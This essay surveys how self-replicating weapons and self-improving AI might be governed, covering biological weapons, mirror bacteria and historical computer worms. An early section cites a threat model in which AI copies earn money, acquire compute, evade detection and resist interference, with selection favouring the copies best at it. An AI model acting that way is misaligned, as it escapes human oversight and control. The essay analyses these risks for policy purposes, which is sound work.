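# Self-replicating weapons and self-improving AI: the threats and how they might be governed

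## Self-replication, self-improvement and the argument for acting early

A self-replicating weapon is a biological, digital or mechanical weapon that makes working copies of itself after release. Contagious pathogens copy themselves inside the people they infect, and computer worms copy themselves onto the machines they break into. Recursive self-improvement is a different process in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Both dangers can grow without further human help. Governments mostly regulate a technology after they have seen what it does, which may be too late for dangers that grow this way.

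### Copies and capability

Self-replication produces more copies of a system without making each one more capable. The thousandth copy of a computer worm can do no more than the first, and the harm comes from the number of copies. Self-improvement makes the system itself more capable and doesn't require more copies. A company could train a far better model and run it on the same chips in the same building, without anything escaping. Either property can occur without the other. The smallpox virus replicates without designing improvements to itself, and an AI system can write training code for its successor without copying itself.

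An AI system could in principle both replicate and improve itself. Self-replication means that the system sets up a running copy of itself on another computer without human help. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), to keep this going the system would have to earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain its copies, and adapt when people put obstacles in its way.

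"Recursive self-improvement" is the looser term. Some AI companies use it for any feedback from AI into the making of better models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to humans doing none, and includes cases in which the gains soon fade. The broad usage is more practical, provided that "fully autonomous" marks the cases in which no human takes part. In the broad sense, self-improvement has gone on for years, since programmers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. The fully autonomous kind has not arrived, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research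 and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The further hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, that recursive self-improvement would make AI capability grow ever faster, does not follow from the fact that AI helps to build AI.

Self-replication and self-improvement could reinforce each other. Copies of a capable AI system can do AI research, and if they find a way to run the system on half as many chips, the same chips will run twice as many copies. Ord therefore treats the AI workforce as compute (the specialised chips and running time that AI models need) multiplied by efficiency. This could all happen inside one company's data centres.

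The combination would look different outside them. The copies of a worm mostly exploit the same flaw, so one repair can stop them all. Copies of an AI system that could alter itself would vary, and Grey and Segerie argue that the copies better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference would then replace the rest through selection, whatever the developer had intended. This inference from biology is reasonable, though it assumes that the copies survive long enough to vary.

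Less directly, better AI could also help people build other kinds of replicators. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) mention engineered pathogens and, more speculatively, tiny self-replicating machines. These machines are distantly related to the self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John von Neumann described in the 1940s.

### The arithmetic of copying

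If every copy goes on making copies at a steady rate, the population multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the number of copies at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the population's doubling time. T depends on how much faster new copies appear than old ones disappear.

The number of copies grows only if the reproduction number, R, is above one. R is the average number of working copies that each copy produces. At R = 2 the population doubles with every generation, and at R = 1.1 it takes a little over seven generations to double. At R = 0.9, a thousand copies produce 900, which produce 810, and the outbreak dies out after about 10,000 copies in all. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without finding every copy. If R is 3, they have to prevent slightly more than two-thirds of the copying for the outbreak to die out.

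The speed of spread depends on how long a generation lasts as well as on R. A pathogen and a worm could both have an R of 3 and spread at very different speeds. If the pathogen needs a week per generation, infections double about every four and a half days, and a health ministry might have time to meet between doublings. If the worm needs a minute, infections double every 38 seconds.

No population grows like this for ever. Pathogens run out of people to infect, worms run out of vulnerable computers, machines run out of materials, and AI systems run out of chips. The usual way to write this down is the logistic equation, in which the growth rate shrinks as the population N nears a ceiling K:

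dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K)

While N is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exactly exponential, with k equal to about 0.69 divided by the doubling time. As N approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and the curve flattens, giving it an S shape.

Suppose someone releases a single copy of a program that doubles in number every hour. Defenders who respond a day later face 2^24 copies, or about 17 million, unless the program runs out of computers to infect first. If only a million computers are vulnerable, they face about 944,000 copies, on nearly every computer the program could reach. If ten times as many computers were vulnerable, the program would need only about three more hours to reach nearly all of them. Slowing the copying helps defenders far more. With a doubling time of two hours, the same day's delay multiplies the copies by 4,096.

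Self-improvement need not follow this curve, because the growth rate may rise or fall as improvements become easier or harder to make with each generation.

### The argument for regulating first

The case for regulating before the threat exists has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Self-replicating and self-improving systems can grow faster than institutions can respond.
2. Release may be irreversible.
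3. One careless actor is enough to start the growth.
4. Competition discourages restraint among those who could hold back.
5. Governments should therefore have rules in place before the first release, because rules made afterwards may come too late.

The claim that replication can outpace governments is mostly arithmetic, since many replicators double in days or less and legislatures take months or years to act. Defence is often slower too, because a virus spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture, ship and inject each dose of vaccine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They also apply the claim about speed to self-improvement, where it rests on forecasts. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. They call their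 evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but conclude that governments must prepare in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

Governance already lags behind technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Clarke and Whittlestone trace it to several causes: developers know more than regulators, companies can pay higher salaries, and interest groups lobby to keep the rules that suit them. These causes slow governance even without exponential growth. Exponential growth makes the lag more harmful, and it can make acting early better than following the usual advice to wait for better evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of border closures in a pandemic, which work best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may no longer work by the time they know more.

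The argument for acting early depends more on irreversibility than on speed. Societies have often regulated late and still succeeded. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, notes that millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up, yet control eventually caught up. But the article counts late control as a success only where nature is forgiving and there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change. A contagious agent at large in the world could easily fail that condition, though it might not, since an outbreak with R below one ends by itself. This is why the premise is worded with "may".

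The growth rule also explains why one careless actor could be enough. The starting number N0 matters little, since a state that releases a thousand copies is only about ten doublings ahead of an individual who releases one. With conventional weapons, the size of the arsenal limits the damage, and poor or clumsy actors can do less of it. Grey and Segerie make the general point that when many people have access to a catastrophic tool, any one of them can cause a catastrophe. The premise of wide access fits self-improvement less well, because few careless actors can afford to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Chan and colleagues put the companies' spending, as a share of American output, above that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

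Those few do compete, though. An automated research workforce would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and governments worry about rival countries gaining a similar advantage. The R Street Institute (2023) described some American policymakers as afraid of falling behind China and others as afraid of runaway AI. A country that acts on the first fear will find it hard to act on the second. CityNews reported that several heads of AI companies joined a call to slow development in September 2026. Competition may constrain them less than the premise suggests, or they may have called for a common slowdown because none of them wanted to slow down alone.

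### The case against early rules

The classic objection to acting early is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The early lack of knowledge is an argument against early rules, and it is as much a part of the dilemma as the later difficulty of control, which advocates of such rules like to cite.

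Lawmakers who do not know what form a danger will take may regulate the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that some early attempts to govern cyberspace over-extended. A rule written for one design of AI system may also miss the design that turns out to matter. The newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues for this view without playing down the stakes. Its author treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility and complains that the public relies on faith in the companies, but he opposes safety standards for now, chiefly because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones.

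Early rules also favour established companies, which can spread the cost of licences and audits over larger revenues than newcomers can. Chan and colleagues, who want more oversight, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Regulators cannot easily confine the burden to dangerous projects. In the modelling study *Both eyes open* (2023), regulators who deterred more unsafe conduct often became more likely to slow companies down where the risk was low.

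Early restrictions can also deprive people of benefits. If faster AI research would bring a cure forward by ten years, a rule that prevents it would lead to the deaths of people who fall ill in the meantime, and repealing the rule later could not undo those deaths. A commentator for UnHerd (2026) calls attempts to prevent self-improving AI futile and argues that governments should protect critical infrastructure instead. In terms of the growth rule, this would lower the ceiling rather than stop the release.

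Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is easier to undo, acting too early or acting too late. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but a released pathogen may be impossible to recall, which favours acting early. However, laws also become hard to repeal as agencies and licence-holders come to depend on them, and a country that restrains itself may give a lasting lead to one that does not.

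Collingridge offered several remedies for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling list them, and they include keeping several technical options open, making technology tolerant of error, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two other approaches, flexible rules that change as evidence comes in and early forecasts of what a technology might do. Flexible rules are attractive where harm builds up over years, but with a replicator that doubled every hour, the evidence and the damage would arrive on the same day. Chan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. This seems the best answer to Collingridge so far, if officials can agree beforehand on what evidence would trigger the measures.

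His objection is also weaker against some threats than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have done best with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, and that the areas where they have done worst include diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. Copying is a familiar way to cause harm, and people can understand what an R of 3 would mean before they see a new pathogen. Whether self-improvement would lead to explosive growth at all is disputed, so early rules for it rest on less knowledge. But self-improvement may be easier to control. The same article attributes part of nuclear power's safety record to the small number of plants and the competence of their operators, and frontier AI development is also concentrated in a few places for now.

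### The tools

Governments, companies and scientists have roughly seven kinds of tool.

- Prohibition by treaty: states promise one another not to develop, hold or use something, preferably with verification, the means by which each checks that the others keep the promise.
- Criminal law: a state punishes people who build or release it.
- Control of materials or compute: governments or suppliers restrict the physical inputs, from pathogen samples to AI chips.
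- Licensing and audit: a developer needs permission to proceed, and outsiders inspect the work.
- Company thresholds: a developer promises to add safeguards or stop once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.
- Professional self-restraint: researchers agree among themselves to leave certain work undone.
- Emergency response: authorities and network operators detect a release, isolate it and clean up.

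Most of these tools are meant to prevent the first release. The main exception is emergency response, which has to push R below one before there are too many copies for that to matter. Several of the tools also assume that a human can observe the system, judge it and step in. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* casts doubt on whether this will remain possible in the next phase of AI development.

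Nine cases cover the threats and the tools for governing them. Biological weapons and computer worms come first, because they already copy themselves and governments have long experience with them. Self-replicating nanomachines are an example of a threat debated before anyone has built it. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, do not copy themselves, but automated factories could bring them closer to doing so. AI systems that copy themselves and AI systems that build better AI are the newest forms of the two threats. The remaining three cases are attempts at control: the limits that AI companies set for themselves, the first laws on the most capable models, and the proposals for an international agreement. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face put the companies' limits under strain.

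## Biological weapons and mirror life

Contagious pathogens are the oldest self-replicating weapons and the only ones states have banned outright by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972 and had 184 member states by 2022, according to CBW Events. The ban also covers non-contagious agents, which the armed forces that built biological weapons mostly preferred.

### Why most programmes avoided contagion

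Anthrax was a standard choice for twentieth-century biological weapons programmes. The bacteria multiply inside a person who inhales the spores, but patients almost never infect anyone else, so the reproduction number between people is close to zero. Much as with a chemical weapon, the number of casualties depends on how much the attacker releases and where, so military planners could plan its use. The United States kept anthrax, tularaemia, botulinum toxin and similar agents, hardly any of which spread from person to person, until President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

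An attacker who releases a contagious agent chooses only where the outbreak begins. After that, its course depends on who meets whom, and the disease can reach the attacker's own soldiers, allies and civilians. Japanese forces spread cholera and other diseases in the Chinese province of Zhejiang in 1942, and by one widely cited account more than 1,700 of their own troops died. Contagion is also slow. Smallpox is useless for winning a battle because it takes nearly two weeks to produce symptoms in each new patient.

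The Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon anyway, for use against cities on another continent, where delay mattered less and distance gave its own population some protection. It could also vaccinate its own people. Other countries had stopped vaccinating by the time the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, or stopped soon after, so each year more of the world's population had no immunity. The Soviet Union had supplied much of the vaccine for the eradication campaign.

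Much of what outsiders know about the smallpox programme comes from Ken Alibek, who had been deputy head of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the Soviet weapons work. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described a stockpile of about 20 tonnes of smallpox agent and plans to load it onto intercontinental missiles. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm those details, because Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

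In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. A former Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on an island in that sea. If he was right, the distance between the test site and the town did not fully protect the population. The authorities sealed off the town, vaccinated about 50,000 people and stopped the outbreak, but they already knew the disease and had a vaccine for it.

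### A ban on purposes

States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. They promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

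Under Article I, whether an agent is legal depends on its intended use, not on a list of forbidden organisms. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The negotiators finished before genetic engineering was a working technique, yet their wording covers engineered pathogens because it applies to agents whatever their origin or method of production. A list would have needed an amendment for each new organism, and a weapons designer could have looked for one that wasn't on it.

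The disadvantage is that inspectors can't observe purpose, because vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment and employ people with the same training. Quantity offers some evidence, since a government would struggle to explain several tonnes of anthrax as vaccine research. But this evidence is weakest for contagious agents, because a small culture can start an outbreak and a laboratory can always grow more.

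The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Western governments accepted this in 1972, even though the Soviet Union had a veto on the Council, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value and had already decided to give them up.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty. Within two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that went on to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The first senior scientist to defect brought detailed evidence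 in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force, President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of it.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) nonetheless credits the convention with an "underlying success", because biological weapons did not become as widespread as commentators had feared, and says the convention played a major part in this. That may be right, but most armed forces already had reasons to think such weapons unreliable, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the convention.

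### The failed protocol

In the 1990s member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added verification. States would have declared their relevant laboratories and plants to a new international organisation, which could then have visited them. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which ran the talks, shows how little the states had settled. Square brackets mark disputed wording, and they surround the deadline for a state's first declaration and even the mention of the organisation that would receive it.

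By 2001 the negotiators had two drafts of the protocol, a "rolling" text that had grown through the talks and a "composite" text meant to replace it. The United States rejected the group's work that summer, including both texts, as CBW Events notes. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

The first of these arguments follows from the purpose test, because a visit may wrongly reassure inspectors if a weapons plant looks like a vaccine plant. But the Soviet case suggests that visits can still reveal a good deal. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, despite their hosts' denials. A large programme is hard to disguise from people who know what a vaccine plant needs, but a small one run by a few people with a freezer might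 well pass inspection.

### The talks in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group's task is to develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures". Verification is one of its seven topics, which also include scientific advice, help for a country under attack and the sharing of biological technology for peaceful uses.

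The group decides by consensus, so any member state can block the result. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. It added a session in February 2026, which made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August it met for another five days. On the first morning, delegates refused to approve in formal session wording that they had accepted in private consultations, and the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked what the consultations had been for.

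Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Exports caused some of the longest arguments. Some countries want freer access to biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

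By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The report is further from completion than this figure suggests, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions and states need not stand by any paragraph if the whole report fails.

Even full agreement would not produce inspections, because the verification passages mostly settle what a further working group would discuss. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the facilitator proposes three topics modelled on Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. More than fifty years after the convention was signed, member states are still negotiating the agenda for talks about how to check compliance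 with the purpose test.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's tenth session, the last before the mandate expires, for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. All member states will then meet from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which is due to receive the group's report. Meyer has warned that measures not ready to take effect in 2027 might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032. He also told delegates that researchers had recently used AI to design viruses not seen in nature, and that governments' capacity to prevent misuse of such abilities might fall behind.

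Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about December, but that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether they should instead work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol might help with investigations of alleged attacks, but these come after a release, when a contagious agent may already be spreading.

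### The warning about mirror life

A group of biologists asked for a ban on mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. All known life makes its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" building blocks and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. Chemists can produce mirror images of many of these molecules, with the same composition but the opposite shape, like a left and a right glove. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of such mirror-image molecules. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if people build them.

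In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that people should not create mirror life. The article appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health. Some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology, and most say they were sceptical of the danger at first.

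They argue that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might respond weakly or hardly at all to a mirror bacterium. Some experimental evidence supports this. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments, but mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably provoke antibodies. By the same argument, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them.

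If so, a mirror bacterium could infect an unusually wide range of humans, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water. It could use fewer nutrients, but fewer things would kill it. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. According to McCarty and Moorhouse's summary in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the technical report includes the possible extinction of vulnerable species. They add that the risks are uncertain and that it is best not to find out.

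The scientists concluded that laboratories could not work safely with mirror bacteria. A designer could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and high-containment laboratories have accidents. Someone else could remove the safeguard on purpose, which would be much easier than building the first mirror cell. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could spread such countermeasures through every ecosystem the bacteria might reach.

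They therefore recommend that governments forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support it. They would also stop researchers from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, which are both steps toward mirror bacteria, and would consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, some of which are already useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. They also want open, international research on detection and on how immune systems react to mirror molecules, none of which requires a mirror organism.

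Estimates of how long it would take to create mirror life vary widely. The *Science* article gives at least a decade, and two of its signatories, writing for Think Global Health, give 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the *Science* article, says, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

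Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that a synthetic cell they had assembled from non-living chemicals copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Its molecules had ordinary handedness, and it was not alive in the usual sense. The same article cites a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the path to a mirror bacterium.

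### Official responses

Scientists met to discuss the warning in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Governments and international bodies responded quickly compared with the weapons talks. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, a label for work that could make biological agents more harmful, and barred federal funding for it. Another conference met in Singapore at the end of September.

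None of these measures binds laboratories worldwide. The American rule blocks only federal funding, so a private company or a foreign government could still pay for the work. Article I of the convention would cover a mirror bacterium that a state built as a weapon. But the convention would permit a company to build one to manufacture drugs, because that purpose is peaceful, even though an accidental release could be as harmful as a deliberate one.

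RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) aims for every actor capable of building a mirror organism to choose not to. The researchers reject the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms as they appear, because the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify a first mirror organism could spread quickly. Their goal is very demanding because it allows no exceptions, and it depends on other countries' choices, which American policy can influence but not determine.

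Voluntary rules are contentious too. Adamala and colleagues named the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, as one inspiration for governing mirror life. At the August talks in Geneva, the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence in the working group's report that mentioned these guidelines.

### Doubts about the danger and the red line

No one has observed a mirror bacterium, so the whole case is extrapolated from molecules to organisms. British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but might also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. The Russian-language KZ24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports their doubts and cautions against claims that such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life.

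The *Science* signatories point out that bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and that in healthy animals the immune system clears them away. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might not need any special means of infection, only the ability to grow. Whether it could grow fast enough on the nutrients inside a body is an open question, and experiments with mirror molecules can settle only part of it.

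This uncertainty would be a stronger argument against a ban if mirror bacteria offered large benefits, but Adamala and colleagues find few, and other methods exist for making the same molecules. If a ban proved mistaken, science would miss an impressive achievement and perhaps a convenient way to manufacture some drugs. Building the bacteria could be an irreversible mistake, so a ban on the organism itself seems justified even if the danger is improbable.

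A ban on the earlier steps is harder to justify, because the methods that would lead to a mirror cell also produce useful medicines. More than 20 approved drugs contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid, the mirror image of the usual kind. The Straits Times article, by organisers of the Singapore conference, reports no consensus among scientists on which step a ban should start at. A ban that starts early will obstruct medical research, but under one that starts late, a laboratory could stop legally just short of a living cell and leave a short step for someone less careful. The article proposes closer scrutiny as research begins to combine the abilities needed to make a mirror cell. This is sensible, but reviewers would have to know about privately funded work to scrutinise it.

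### Lessons for other replicators

The purpose test would work well for replicators that people build to cause harm. Lawmakers would not have to predict the design, and they could ban hostile self-replicating machines in almost the same words. The test would do little about systems that people build for good reasons and then fail to control. A company that uses AI to develop better AI has a peaceful purpose, as would a drug company with a mirror bacterium. A rule against that kind of danger has to forbid or limit the activity itself, whatever the motive. Lawmakers then have to decide where the activity begins, as biologists are trying to do with mirror life.

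Mirror life is also the best example so far of scientists proposing a norm against a technology before it exists. It partly answers Collingridge's objection that too little is known about a technology early on, because immunologists could reason from known molecules to an organism nobody had built. But this restraint meant giving up unusually little, since the expected benefits were small and no industry depended on them. Most governments that signed the weapons convention also gave up something they thought they could do without. Neither case is good evidence that companies or states would give up a technology they expected to make them rich or powerful.

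The Soviet programme shows the danger of a treaty without verification. The treaty restrained states that meant to keep it, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran the largest programme. If a weapon is contagious, a single violator could defeat the treaty's purpose.

Mirror life may be easier to police than ordinary pathogens, because a laboratory would need unusual chemicals that suppliers could track. Suppliers might also be able to track the specialised chips that advanced AI depends on. They could not stop someone from making a computer worm, which takes only an ordinary computer.

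## Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, an American appeals court, distinguished worms from viruses. It said a virus attaches itself to a computer's operating system and can infect other computers that use files from the infected one. People have released many worms since the 1980s, some as experiments, some for money and a few as weapons. Several spread much further than their makers intended.

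Most worms exploit a flaw in a particular piece of software. An infected computer searches for others with the same flaw and installs a copy of the worm on each one it finds, and each copy then does the same. The spread accelerates at first, then levels off along a logistic curve because more and more attempts reach computers that are already infected.

### The Morris worm

In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to show how weak internet security was. According to the Second Circuit, he wanted it to spread widely without slowing anyone's computer or drawing attention. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and usually did not install another if it did. Morris feared that programmers would protect their computers by setting them to always report a copy, so he designed the worm to install another anyway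 one time in seven.

Morris had underestimated how often the copies would check the same computer. A machine that received 70 checks would end up with about ten extra copies, each sending out checks of its own. Switching a computer off killed the worm, and he had expected people to do so every week or two, but the copies piled up much faster.

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 and soon realised it was out of control. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. Computers crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but he had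 got one number wrong and could not correct it once the copies were on other people's computers.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 GMT on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the worm's growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), using traffic that reached networks they were monitoring.

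The worm picked at random from about 4.3 billion internet addresses. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected computers, so roughly one attempt in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable computer. Each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second on average, enough to infect another computer about every 14 seconds. These figures imply that the number of copies doubled about every ten seconds. The researchers estimated a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, for the first minute. The difference may mean that more computers were vulnerable than they could count.

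The number of Slammer copies at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes about 130 in a minute and nearly 18,000 in two. Growth slowed after about three minutes, partly because the copies sent so much traffic that they interfered with one another. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers.

Network operators responded quickly, and many began blocking Slammer within an hour. Blocking was easy because the worm's traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that little else needed. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, which was nearly complete before the first filters went up. To hold Slammer to 1,000 computers, operators would have had to block it everywhere within about 85 seconds of the first copy. The Code Red worm of 2001 infected more computers,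 over 359,000, but its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes, so they would roughly triple during an hour's delay.

If the owners of half the vulnerable computers had installed Microsoft's patch beforehand, Slammer would have had half as many computers to infect. Its random attempts would also have succeeded half as often, so the number of infected computers would have taken twice as long to double. Slammer would still have reached most of the unpatched computers within minutes.

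Although Slammer contained no destructive instructions, its traffic led to cancelled flights, disabled cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same group's journal article. The researchers warned that a better-designed worm could stop searching after ten minutes and lie dormant, and that defenders might then need hours or days to identify the attack. They concluded that defences against fast worms have to work automatically.

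### Stuxnet and NotPetya

A security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Journalists have since reported, citing mostly unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither government has officially admitted this. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm spread through USB sticks and local networks until someone carried it inside. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while operators saw normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

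By September 2010 Symantec, another security company, had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Accounts differ on how the worm spread so widely. Officials told *The New York Times* that a programming error let a new version escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. Security researchers traced the early infections to Iranian companies outside the plant, which suggests that the attackers needed to infect outsiders to reach Natanz.

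Stuxnet's makers limited its damage better than its spread. They programmed it to sabotage only equipment set up like that at Natanz, and to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. But anyone who found a copy could study how it worked.

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya worm through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread by itself inside the networks it reached, partly using a tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had leaked. It made the computers' data unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered the data.

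The attack was aimed at Ukraine, but it spread through the networks that connected multinational companies' Ukrainian offices to their other offices. Within hours the worm had crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $870 million. It also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The usual estimate of the worldwide damage, about $10 billion, comes from the White House. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed it to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The estimate is rough because many victims never published their losses.

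### Criminal law

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law of 1986. The court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage as well as the unauthorised access. The Second Circuit held that intending the access was enough.

This rule is useful for governing replicators because someone who releases one may sincerely not expect the harm. But it does not cover every careless person. Congress wanted to spare people who access someone else's computer by mistake, so a researcher whose worm accidentally escaped from a test network might not have broken this provision.

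The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted in 2001. It had 82 parties in June 2026, not including Russia or China, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The text, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), requires each party to criminalise entering computers without permission, damaging data and seriously hindering a computer's operation. Parties must also criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for these purposes, though they may opt out of parts of this duty. All these offences require intent, and authorised security testing is exempt.

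The convention describes what an offender does without naming any technology. According to the committee's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), this wording is meant to always cover new forms of malicious software. The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention has the same advantage.

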